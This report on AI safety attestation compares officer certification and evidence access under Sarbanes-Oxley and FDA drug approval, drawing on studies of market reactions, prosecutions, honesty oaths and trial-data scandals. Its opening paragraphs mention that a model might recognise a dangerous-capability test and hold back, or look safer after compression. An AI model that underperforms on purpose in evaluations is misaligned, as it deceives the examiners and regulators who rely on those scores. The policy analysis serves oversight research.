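The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the sealed area, and the compressed version answered 51% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version. A similar drop in a test of dangerous abilities could make a model look safer than it is. The chip can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two are equally dangerous.

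The chip also can't show that the examiner chose good questions, that the model didn't recognize the test and hold back, or that the score means the model is safe. The examiner would have to sign for those judgements. And because the developer may have run another test on a different computer and got more alarming results, an officer would still have to sign that there were no other results.

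## Does signing change what executives report? The record since Sarbanes-Oxley

American chief executives and finance chiefs have had to certify their companies' accounts since August 2002, so there are more than twenty years of evidence on what an officer's signature does. But long before 2002, public companies had to publish accounts, outside auditors had to examine them, and senior officers signed the annual report. Congress kept these safeguards and added the certificate. The evidence therefore doesn't show what would happen if a frontier developer's officer signed one page about biological testing with no disclosure or outside audit to support it.

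### What the officers sign

The Act calls for three statements from a company's managers and one from its auditor. Several concern internal controls, which are procedures meant to catch errors and theft, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment.

| Section | Who makes the statement | What it covers | Penalty if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Chief executive and finance chief, every quarter | As far as the officer knows, the report has no material falsehood or misleading omission; the officer has evaluated the controls | Civil |
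| 906 | The same two officers, every quarter | The report fully complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances | Criminal: up to 10 years and $1 million, or 20 years and $5 million if wilful |
| 404(a) | Management, once a year | Whether the controls over financial reporting work | General securities law |
| 404(b) | The outside auditor, once a year | The auditor's own opinion on those controls | General securities law and audit regulation |

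Section 302 (U.S. Code, 2010) also requires the officer to certify that they have reviewed the report. The SEC enforces the section in civil proceedings, where it can seek fines or ban someone from running a public company.

Section 906 is well known for threatening executives with prison if they certify false reports. *Is Sarbanes-Oxley Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge?* (Salky and Rosman, 2004) explains that an officer who certifies a report knowing it is false faces the lower of two maximum sentences. The government has accepted that, to get the higher one, it must also prove the officer knew the act was illegal. Before Sarbanes-Oxley passed in 2002, anyone who knowingly and wilfully filed a false report with the SEC already risked ten years in prison, and the Act increased that penalty too.

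Salky and Rosman point out that an officer who knows the accounts are wrong can avoid lying if the company holds the report back, and that the law then fines the company only $100 a day. Investors would punish the delay much more severely.

### The summer of 2002

On 27 June 2002, a month before Congress passed the Act, the SEC ran something close to an experiment when it ordered the top two officers of companies with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear to the accuracy of their latest accounts. An officer who could not had to describe, also under oath, what would make the statement incorrect. The SEC estimated that the paperwork would take about 25 hours. The SEC (2002) list named 947 companies, of which roughly 690 had to respond by 14 August.

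Nearly all the executives swore to their companies' financial reports. CNN/Money's *SEC's not-so-sweet 16* (2002) reported that the SEC's final tally faulted 16 companies, many of which, including Enron, WorldCom and Adelphia, had well-known accounting problems.

Several groups of economists then asked whether investors had learned anything, using a method called an event study. For each company they estimate how its share price usually moves with the market, and then calculate

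abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where a and b come from an earlier, quieter period. Suppose a is zero and a share usually rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If it rises 2% on such a day, the abnormal return is 0.8%, or 80 basis points. If investors treated a chief executive's oath as good news, the abnormal return on the day of the oath should be positive on average.

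*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) examined 688 companies with the August deadline. It found no significant market response when companies certified, and none on 15 August for those that had failed to certify. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that this was because the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

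Banks were different, according to Hirtle (2003), *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*. Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied 40 bank holding companies, all of which certified. On the day each bank certified, its shares rose by an average of 20 to 30 basis points more than expected, which could have been chance. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained more than 200 basis points, and the banks that had not yet certified gained 45 to 75 on the same day. Hirtle thinks investors saw the first two certifications and concluded that the other banks would probably certify too. Adding each bank's gain on 31 July to its gain on its own certification day gives 85 to 100 basis points, or $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

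The estimate deserves some caution because Hirtle added the 31 July gains after the simpler test produced a weak result, and much of the total comes from a single day's trading. But two checks support it. The 25 next-largest bank holding companies, which the order did not cover, showed no gain on the same days, so good news about banking in general probably does not explain the result. The gain also remained when Hirtle looked only at banks that had not filed a quarterly report on the day they certified. The gain was larger for banks whose business was harder for outsiders to judge.

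Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found a positive average return among certifying companies. The gap between the buying and selling prices of their shares also narrowed, which suggests that traders worried less about dealing with someone better informed. Returns were higher for companies that were under investigation, that recognised revenue aggressively, or that had used Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

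Griffin (2003), working with David Lont, measured the size of price movements regardless of direction. Prices moved unusually sharply around the SEC's order, the Act's passage and the first certified filings. Griffin told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost. He and Lont also criticised Bhattacharya and colleagues for including the event days in the benchmark for normal movement, which makes unusual movements harder to detect.

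These studies disagree about the average company, so any average effect was probably small. In the two that found gains, the gains were largest among companies that investors had reason to doubt or had trouble understanding. That is mildly encouraging for attestation in AI, since outsiders know very little about frontier developers' tests. But even at the hard-to-read banks, others checked the evidence behind the officers' oaths. Auditors examined the banks' accounts, and the Federal Reserve spot-checked the figures the banks reported to it.

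A share price also can't show whether the accounts became more truthful. A rise means investors believed a company more than they had the day before, but they may have been wrong. If the price didn't move, investors may have already trusted the accounts, expected the oath, or thought a liar would swear as readily as anyone else. If the prospect of swearing had led an officer to correct the books quietly beforehand, the oath would have worked without moving the price on the day.

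Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was one of the officers who swore to their companies' accounts on 14 August 2002, but HealthSouth's accounts were false.

### Criminal cases

HealthSouth overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. In March 2003 two of its former executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to several crimes, including false certification. That October a grand jury indicted HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, charged him with false certification, conspiracy, several kinds of fraud, false statements and money laundering.

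CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* recounts that the jury acquitted Scrushy on every charge in June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation. The government's case had seemed very strong. Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, and PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges* reported that five former finance chiefs testified against him.

By then only one of the 36 counts was for false certification, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). Lawyers quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* thought the verdict showed little about section 906 itself. The certification count failed with the rest because the jury did not decide that Scrushy knew of the fraud. If it had, a conviction for false certification would have followed almost automatically.

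In the deterrence inequality, a signature is supposed to raise q, the chance of proving that someone knew a statement was false. The HealthSouth case shows that a signature may raise q very little. Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, which hardly anyone disputed. Prosecutors still had to prove that he knew the accounts were false, and they relied mostly on witnesses who had admitted to fraud themselves and hoped for lighter sentences. The result was the opposite in a civil suit that shareholders brought on the company's behalf, where the standard of proof was lower. In 2009 an Alabama judge found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

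A later case, against executives of the Delaware bank Wilmington Trust, failed for a reason that matters more for AI. Prosecutors accused them of hiding bad loans from regulators and investors. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, the indictment had nineteen counts, three of which charged David Gibson, the finance chief, with false certification. The bank had to report loans that were 90 days or more past due. The defence argued that the loans in question were not past due because the bank had extended them. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, the trial judge refused to let the jury see regulatory guidance that appeared to support this reading. The jury convicted the defendants on all charges in 2018, and Gibson was sentenced to six years in prison.

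In January 2021 a federal appeals court reversed former Wilmington Trust executives' convictions for false statements and certification and ordered acquittals on those charges (Delaware Business Now, *Convictions of former Wilmington Trust executives tossed*, 2021). It sent the conspiracy and securities fraud charges back for a possible new trial. Under the rule the court applied, the government has to show that a statement was false under every objectively reasonable reading of the reporting instructions, even if the defendant meant to lie and never believed a reading that made the statement true (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Delaware, *Statement of U.S. Attorney David C. Weiss*).

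"Past due" is fairly precise compared with the terms used in AI safety. An officer who certified that a model gives "no serious help" with a biological weapon could suggest half a dozen reasonable meanings for "serious". Under the Wilmington rule, a prosecutor would have to prove the certification false under every one. An AI law could avoid much of this problem by defining the result to be certified, such as a score below 40 on a named test with the filters off.

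### The civil record

Prosecutors seldom charge executives under section 906, and in both of these cases they added it to fraud charges. Civil enforcement of section 302 ought to be easier because the rule covers carelessness as well as lying, but the SEC has rarely used it against carelessness.

*SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004) describes an early case, the SEC's complaint against Cedric Kushner Promotions, a boxing promoter. The SEC alleged that the chief executive had signed both the annual report and the certificate without reading either or taking any steps to check them. Even in this case, a securities lawyer thought the SEC would probably have sued without the certificate, because the rest of the alleged conduct was so bad.

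Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, reviewed two decades of enforcement and found that cases against officers of S&P 500 companies were "nearly nonexistent". In a summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), they count fewer than two dozen certification actions from 2020 to 2024. The SEC brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 alone. Most certification claims were added to fraud cases, usually against officers of small companies. The SEC had never brought a case solely because an officer certified carelessly, and had apparently brought just one solely because an officer knowingly certified something false.

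They blame the SEC, which they say generally avoids pursuing executives of large companies. A more favourable explanation is that the certificate has made officers careful, so few sign carelessly. The figures can't rule that out, but if the rule deterred everyone, it would not usually appear as an extra claim in fraud cases. These extra claims may still be useful, because an officer who won't admit to fraud may agree to settle a claim of carelessness. The SEC has settled many certification claims on that basis.

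As of 2025, a false certificate under Sarbanes-Oxley carried a maximum of twenty years in prison, but almost no executives at large companies had faced even a civil case over the certificate alone. California gave up the perjury clause in SB 1047 after a long fight. The Sarbanes-Oxley record suggests that a modest civil penalty, regularly enforced, would have mattered more than that clause.

### Management's word against checked evidence

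Section 404 allows a more direct comparison of the two tools. Managers report on their own controls, and at larger companies an auditor tests the same controls and gives a separate opinion. If a control has a flaw that could let through a material error, the company has to report a "material weakness". Companies dislike reporting one because investors then learn that the accounts may be unreliable.

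Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, checked whether companies reported weaknesses in their controls when they should have. They studied companies that later restated their accounts, withdrawing and correcting published figures, because of errors linked to such weaknesses. Only about a third had acknowledged the weakness while the figures were wrong, and the share fell over time.

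Companies that needed to raise money had more to gain from hiding a weakness and, as the deterrence inequality would predict, were less likely to admit one. Larger companies, those with a large audit firm, and those that paid their auditor more for other services were also less likely to admit a weakness. Companies whose auditors put in more effort were more likely to do so.

Some of the managers who didn't report a weakness may not have known about it, since a weakness is easier to see after it has produced an error. The study can't separate ignorance from concealment, and it leaves out companies that hid a weakness and never had to restate. At many of the companies studied, the auditors had approved the controls too, so this wasn't simply a case of managers deceiving the public while auditors told the truth.

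*Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (Bedard and Graham, 2011) used several large audit firms' records of control flaws found at client companies. Auditors had found about three-quarters of the flaws that remained unfixed at the end of the year, usually by testing the controls themselves. Managers also tended to rate flaws as less severe than the auditors did. Managers who know that an auditor is coming may search less thoroughly, so they might have found more if there had been no audit. Still, auditors found most of these remaining flaws at companies whose officers were certifying every quarter that they had evaluated their controls.

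Managers of small companies must report on their internal controls, but no auditor has to test those controls. The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor's report for these companies, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) studied exempt companies from 2007 to 2014. It estimated that the exemption saved $388 million in audit fees but let some companies report that weak controls were sound. Those companies earned an estimated $719 million less because they left the weaknesses unfixed. Investors were also late to learn of problems that would have reduced the companies' market value by an estimated $935 million.

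The last figure is a different kind of loss from the other two, because the shares would have fallen anyway and the delay shifted the loss to people who bought them in the meantime. The estimates also depend on inferring which companies had hidden weaknesses, because no auditor had checked. Exempt companies are smaller and often have fewer accounting staff, so a comparison with audited companies has to adjust for differences that nobody can measure perfectly. Audit fees also leave out the time a company's staff spend on the audit.

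Cost remains the main argument against the auditor's report. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Cunningham (2025) called for a "targeted, evidence-based reassessment" of section 404(b), saying the aim was to strengthen investor protection by putting accurate reporting first. Frontier developers could hardly claim that they can't afford the audits that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Honest reporting may also have gone unrewarded. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found that after restatements, companies that had kept quiet about their weak controls were no more likely to face lawsuits, SEC sanctions or changes of management than companies that had admitted them. If anything, those that had admitted them fared worse. One likely reason is that an admission can be used as evidence against executives, who can't easily claim that an error took them by surprise after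 they had warned of weak controls.

Meeting the Act's requirements seems to have protected chief executives in another way. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied companies that were temporarily exempt, on largely arbitrary grounds, from a key provision of the Act. After announcing that they had to correct their earnings, these companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executives. Their explanation is that complying with a demanding rule makes a company look legitimate, which reduces the pressure to act when something goes wrong. If AI certificates had the same effect, officers who had completed the required paperwork would be harder to dismiss, which would lower L, the signer's personal loss.

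### Does the act of signing make people honest?

Some supporters of attestation have hoped that, apart from the legal consequences of a false signature, signing one's name reminds people to be honest and makes lying feel worse, whether or not anyone would find out.

The best-known evidence came from *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012). In one laboratory experiment, people solved puzzles for money and then reported their own scores on a form like a tax return. Among those who signed at the top, before filling it in, 37% exaggerated, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. The paper also reported on more than 13,000 customers of a car insurer, who had to state how far they had driven. Customers had a reason to understate their mileage, because a higher figure could mean a higher premium. Those who signed at the top reported about 10%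 more miles. The change cost nothing, and the idea interested both government agencies and companies.

The same researchers, joined by two others, later retested their finding that people are more honest when they sign a form at the beginning instead of the end. *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no benefit from moving the signature, either in five new experiments with 4,559 people or in a close repeat of the original laboratory experiment with 1,235.

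In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The distances were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none higher, which doesn't resemble how people drive. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021. In 2023 Data Colada also reported signs of tampering in the data from the puzzle experiment.

The failure concerned where people sign, so it left open whether a promise of honesty works at all. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*. They asked 44 experts to propose and help choose oaths, and settled on 21. Then 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a game in which they earned money and declared it for tax, some after taking one of the oaths and others without taking any.

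Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved honesty, raising tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect, and neither the experts nor ordinary people could predict which oaths would work best. So the wording matters, and a regulator would have to test it instead of trusting its own judgement.

Conditions in this game were very different from those at a frontier developer. The players were alone, the sums were small, and each player took the oath once, just before deciding. A chief technology officer signs text that lawyers have drafted, after months of argument, with colleagues who want the release to go ahead. The officer may also sign similar text every few months, and an oath probably loses some of its force with repetition. If oaths help at all in such a company, they may help most at its lower levels. For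 example, an engineer about to write up a test could promise to report every run, which would be much closer to the experiment than an officer's certificate is.

### What the certificate added

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that American companies' apparent use of accounting estimates to make their profits look better grew steadily from 1987 until the Act passed in 2002, then fell significantly. One such estimate is how many customers will fail to pay. But after the Act, companies more often changed the business itself to hit a target, for example by cutting research or offering discounts at the end of a quarter. An officer can certify the resulting profits without fear, because they are reported truthfully.

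An AI developer could respond to a certificate in much the same way, by running only comfortable tests.

The decline can't be credited to the certificate, because much else changed at about the same time. The Act created a new regulator for auditors, stopped audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, and protected employees who reported fraud. Arthur Andersen collapsed, and several well-known executives went to prison under older laws. Executives might have become more careful that year even without the Act.

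Researchers can sometimes isolate the effect of section 404(b), because some companies needed the auditor's report and similar ones did not. No such comparison is possible for the certificates, because sections 302 and 906 took effect within weeks of each other for public companies of every size, leaving no similar group of American companies without them.

Voluntary certificates don't settle whether signing changes what executives report. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose officers chose to certify their accounts were less likely to inflate earnings. But officers with accurate accounts have less to fear from signing, so the certificates may only have shown which companies were already honest. A regulator could still use them to decide whom to inspect first, at least until dishonest companies noticed and began to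 sign too.

The certificate may have had most of its effect inside companies, where share prices and court records would barely show it. Officers who had to sign began to collect sub-certificates and hold meetings about what to disclose. This must have caught some errors before they were published, but nobody has a good count of them. The measurable gains come mainly from section 404, under which auditors found flaws that certifying officers had missed or played down. On this record, a legislature that could impose only one of the two on frontier developers would do better to require an examiner. If it also wanted a signature, it should attach the signature to facts the examiner can test.

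## Does access to the data expose what certificates miss? The record of clinical trials

American drug regulators see more of the evidence than most financial auditors do. A company that wants to sell a new drug signs several certificates and also gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the measurements for each patient in its trials, so that the agency's statisticians can repeat the analysis. That evidence exposed a false impression in some well-known cases, but in others the company withheld the part that mattered, or a doctor had invented the patients.

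### What companies sign and what they hand over

| Document | Who signs | What the signer states |
|---|---|---|
| Form FDA 1572 | The doctor in charge at each trial site | They will follow the protocol, supervise the trial, report side effects, keep accurate records and allow inspections |
| Form FDA 3674 | The company or other sponsor | The trials in the submission have met the rules of the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, or those rules don't apply |
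| Debarment certificate | The applicant | It has not used, and will not use, anyone the FDA has banned from work on drug applications |
| Form FDA 3454 | The applicant | The investigators had none of the financial interests the FDA asks about, such as pay that depends on the result |
| Form FDA 356h | An official or agent of the applicant | The data in the application are, to the best of the signer's knowledge, true and accurate |

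Most of these statements concern people and procedures. Only Form 356h, the application form, certifies the data, and it uses the weaker of the two wordings that courts and lawmakers have tried. A wilfully false statement on it is a federal crime.

A drug company must submit extensive evidence with the forms. FDA rules require reports of every investigation of the drug and any other information pertinent to judging it. The company submits the protocol, which sets out how it would run the trial, and the plan for the statistical analysis. It also submits electronic datasets covering every patient and a study report that can run to thousands of pages. It must include the case report forms, on which each site recorded a patient's progress, for anyone who died or who left the trial because of a side effect, and the FDA can request the forms for the other patients.

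An FDA statistician then reruns the main analysis and checks that it follows the plan. The statistician may also try other reasonable methods, such as counting every patient who dropped out as a failure. Inspectors can visit only a small share of the trial sites, where they compare the submitted data with the original medical records. In 2007 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005.

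### A public duty with almost no penalty

Form 3674 refers to a 2007 law that requires the sponsors of many trials (the companies, universities or agencies responsible for them) to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Results are normally due within a year after the last patient is measured for the main outcome. For a decade people disagreed about which trials the law covered, until a new rule settled the question. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

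DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 (41%) on time, 964 late and 1,523 not at all. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and the US government did worst, reporting 31% of its own trials on time. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report than those with few, which suggests that much of the problem was a lack of staff or attention rather than a wish to hide bad news.

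These figures don't show how many Form 3674 certificates were false, because DeVito and colleagues did not match late trials to certificates. Many were probably true when signed, because sponsors often file the form before a trial's results are due, long before they can break the rule.

The FDA could have fined sponsors that reported late more than $10,000 a day for each trial, or over $3.6 million for a year's delay, but it has mostly sent letters. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary warnings and only eight formal notices between 2013 and April 2026. As of July 2026, the FDA's own list, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, showed no fines against any of the eight recipients.

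Enforcement has picked up a little since. On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers whose results appeared to be missing or incomplete. By its own analysis, 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers had no results on the registry. The figure was 36% in 2019, although the two counts are based on different definitions of those trials. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. European sponsors have a similar deadline and a similar record. Pkhakadze (2026) reports in *Key Finding* that 48% of results were posted on time and that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is introducing new enforcement measures.

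A missed deadline is among the easiest violations to prove. Anyone can look up the trial and see that the results are missing, and the FDA doesn't have to show that anybody lied. In the deterrence inequality, p and q are both close to one. But L has been close to zero, and more than half of sponsors missed the deadline.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it has to file its plans with the FDA. The agency therefore knows which trials exist and what each one set out to measure. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked as an FDA reviewer, saw that its files could be used to check medical journals. Companies had submitted 74 trials of 12 antidepressants to the agency, involving 12,564 patients, and Turner and his colleagues looked for each trial in the journals. They published the comparison in the *New England Journal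 of Medicine* in 2008.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared to favour the drug. According to the FDA's reviewers, 51% of all the trials, published and unpublished, were positive. On average, the drugs' apparent benefit was about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

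When Turner and colleagues pooled all the FDA's data for each drug, every drug still beat a placebo, so the companies had not invented the benefit. The literature was misleading because it left out trials and, in 11 cases, because an article emphasised a different result from the one the trial had set out to measure. Most readers had no idea that the missing trials existed, so they didn't treat them as bad news. The unravelling argument predicts that they would have.

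Turner and another group repeated the analysis in 2022 for four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of 30 trials positive, and journals had reported all of those accurately. Journals had also accurately reported seven of the other 15, compared with three of 36 for the older drugs. This large improvement came after the registration laws, though journals and companies had also changed their practices in other ways.

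### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents. Study 329 assigned 275 of them to paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo. A 2001 article on the trial in a leading child psychiatry journal concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective.

The protocol had named two primary outcomes and six secondary ones. Paroxetine did not significantly beat the placebo on any of the eight. Jon Jureidini and colleagues, who went through company documents released in lawsuits, found that the researchers had tested at least 19 further outcomes, and that four of the 27 favoured the drug. With 27 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, a useless drug would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one significant difference:

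1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75.

The outcomes in Study 329 overlapped, so the true figure would have been lower, but readers could not tell from the article how many tests it took to get the positive results.

Suicidal behaviour was harder to see because the article put several cases under "emotional lability", a label that could cover anything from tearfulness to an overdose. In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues, including Jureidini, published a full reanalysis in the *BMJ*, using the company's study report, its patient-level data and a sample of the case report forms. They found that neither drug had worked better than the placebo, and they counted 11 paroxetine patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour. The 2001 article had reported five.

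No summary table would have shown this error, because it lay in how someone had coded individual patients. GSK gave the team access to the forms only through a remote desktop, and the team estimated that reading about a third of them took 1,000 hours. The researchers also had to make their own judgements about how to classify events, and critics pointed out that some of the researchers had already taken a public position against the drug.

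An FDA reviewer had already called Study 329 a failed trial in 2002, and the agency never approved paroxetine for depressed children. But American doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses, and many relied on the article. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to charges that included promoting the drug for patients under 18.

### The Tamiflu reports

Governments spent heavily on the flu drug Tamiflu in the 2000s, partly because they believed it would keep people out of hospital in a pandemic. Britain's stockpile cost £424 million. Much of the support for that belief came from a 2003 article, which found that the drug more than halved hospital admissions. The article pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche, only two of which had appeared in journals.

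Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, had accepted the article in its review of flu drugs. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, asked how the reviewers could vouch for eight trials they had never seen. The reviewers asked Roche for the data but refused to sign the confidentiality agreement it required. The European Medicines Agency released part of the study reports in 2011, and Roche handed over the full set in 2013 after a long public campaign by the *BMJ*.

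The new Cochrane review, published in April 2014, used the full reports of 20 trials of Tamiflu and 26 of a similar drug instead of journal articles. In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions, and it made more people vomit. Reports of pneumonia fell, but most trials had relied on patients or doctors to report it without an X-ray or a strict definition.

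Other researchers with access to the data disagreed. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues published an analysis of Roche's patient-level data in the *Lancet*, with funding that came indirectly from Roche. They found fewer hospital admissions among people with laboratory-confirmed flu. Cochrane had counted everyone in the trials, including people who turned out to have some other illness. A doctor who can't wait for a laboratory test may care more about Cochrane's result. Access to the data let both sides explain why their answers differed, though it didn't settle the argument.

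The FDA had again been more cautious than the journals. It had seen the trial reports before it approved Tamiflu in 1999, and the American label stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications.

### Invented patients

Reanalyzing a trial's data is useful only if the patients are real. In 2001 and 2002, the drug maker Aventis ran a safety study of its antibiotic Ketek in more than 24,000 people at ordinary medical practices across the United States. Aventis paid $400 for each patient enrolled. Anne Kirkman Campbell, who ran a weight-loss clinic in Alabama, enrolled more than 400, many of whom she had made up. Like every investigator in such a study, she had to sign Form 1572, the FDA's "Statement of Investigator".

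A dataset of invented patients can be complete, consistent and easy to reanalyse. FDA inspectors found the fraud by visiting the clinic and reading its paper records. They then inspected nine more sites and found serious violations there too. David Ross, who had reviewed Ketek for the FDA, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that the agency referred four of the ten sites for criminal investigation. Campbell pleaded guilty to mail fraud and was sentenced to almost five years.

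Despite this knowledge, the FDA let Aventis present the study to a panel of outside advisers in January 2003. The panel, unaware of the fraud, voted for approval. The FDA later decided not to rely on the study, and approved Ketek in 2004 based partly on reports from countries where the drug was already on sale. After cases of liver failure, it withdrew two of Ketek's three approved uses in 2007.

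### A second analysis, and no mention of the first

A more recent case involves a temptation closer to the one a frontier developer faces. ChemoCentryx tested Tavneos, its drug for a rare and dangerous inflammation of the blood vessels, in a trial of 331 patients. About half received Tavneos and the rest received a standard steroid. The main measure was how many patients were still in remission after a year.

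FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026) gives the agency's account of what happened in November 2019:

1. On 5 November the company's contractor checked and locked the database. The company then learned which patients had taken which drug.
2. The first analysis gave a p-value of 0.1025. If the drug were no better than the steroid, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The trial needed a value below 0.05, so it had failed.
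3. Company staff who had seen the results picked nine patients for a second look. They had already worked out that reclassifying five of those on Tavneos would turn the failure into a success.
4. An outside expert, who didn't know which drug each patient had taken, reclassified the five as in remission.
5. The company locked the database again on 20 November and repeated the analysis. The p-value was now 0.0132.

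ChemoCentryx sent the FDA only the second result. Five patients, about 3% of those who took the drug, were enough to change the outcome.

Amgen, which bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, has confirmed the main facts but maintains that the changes corrected real errors. Even if each correction was right, the way staff chose the patients would still bias the result. They looked for Tavneos patients wrongly counted as failures and had no reason to look for any wrongly counted as successes. The trial's rules forbade changes after the lock for this reason.

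The FDA had patient-level data, and its reviewers were suspicious. In December 2020 they asked when the company had first seen who received which drug. The company replied that it had frozen the database on 20 November, and did not mention the earlier date. A statistician who reran the analysis on the submitted data would also have got 0.0132, because the data already contained the changes. The review team recommended against approval for other reasons, but more senior officials overruled the team in October 2021, partly because of the main result.

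The first analysis came to light through a lawsuit. Shareholders had sued ChemoCentryx for fraud, and in May 2025 their lawyers filed a report by an expert witness who described it. The FDA demanded an explanation within two months. The shareholders lost their case that August.

According to the FDA, ChemoCentryx had falsely certified that its application was true and accurate. So signing the certification didn't keep the company honest, and the evidence package didn't expose the falsehood. The written statements were still useful because the FDA must withdraw a drug if its application contains an untrue statement of a material fact, even without proof that anyone meant to deceive. A company has much more to lose from the withdrawal of its product than from a $1 million fine.

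The journal that published the trial retracted the paper in June 2026. The European Union revoked its approval of Tavneos in August (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*), and Health Canada announced in *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* that the drug will leave the Canadian market by May 2027. In the United States, Amgen has submitted an outside review of the data and asked for a hearing, according to MedPage Today (2026).

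The FDA approved Tavneos on the basis of one trial, and a second might have raised doubts sooner. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 the most common number of studies supporting a new drug's approval has been one.

### What regulators know and the public doesn't

In the antidepressant, Study 329 and Tamiflu cases, FDA staff had more accurate information about the drugs than the doctors who prescribed them. The journalist Charles Seife measured part of this gap in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015. He identified 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious problems at one or more sites, including false information in 22 of the trials. The trials had led to 78 journal articles, only three of which mentioned what the inspectors had found. The inspection records were heavily redacted, so there may have been many more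 such trials.

Companies can also misdescribe a regulator's decision. When the FDA turns down a drug, it explains why in a private letter. In 2015 FDA officials compared 61 of these letters with what the companies had told the public. In 11 cases the company had issued no press release, and in 13 more the press release gave none of the FDA's reasons. Seven letters mentioned a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one company disclosed this. The officials knew the true reasons, but FDA rules generally barred them from correcting a company by name.

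The agency has started to change this. In July 2025 its commissioner promised that it would publish rejection letters as it sent them. Mondaq's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* argues that the policy conflicts with FDA regulations, which prevent the agency from revealing even that an unapproved application exists. The FDA paused the policy in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company petitioned against it, then resumed it in July with 14 more letters, redacted to protect sensitive information (Fierce Biotech, *FDA plans to release more drug rejection letters*).

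Europe has gone further than the United States in publishing companies' trial reports. After the dispute over Tamiflu, the European Medicines Agency decided to publish the clinical reports that companies submit, and the first appeared in October 2016. Companies can propose redactions, but the agency decides whether to accept them. It suspended most publication at the end of 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam, and began to resume it in 2023. The FDA publishes its own reviewers' assessments of approved drugs but seldom the companies' reports. In 2018 it began a pilot that asked companies to volunteer their reports, which produced reports for only one drug.

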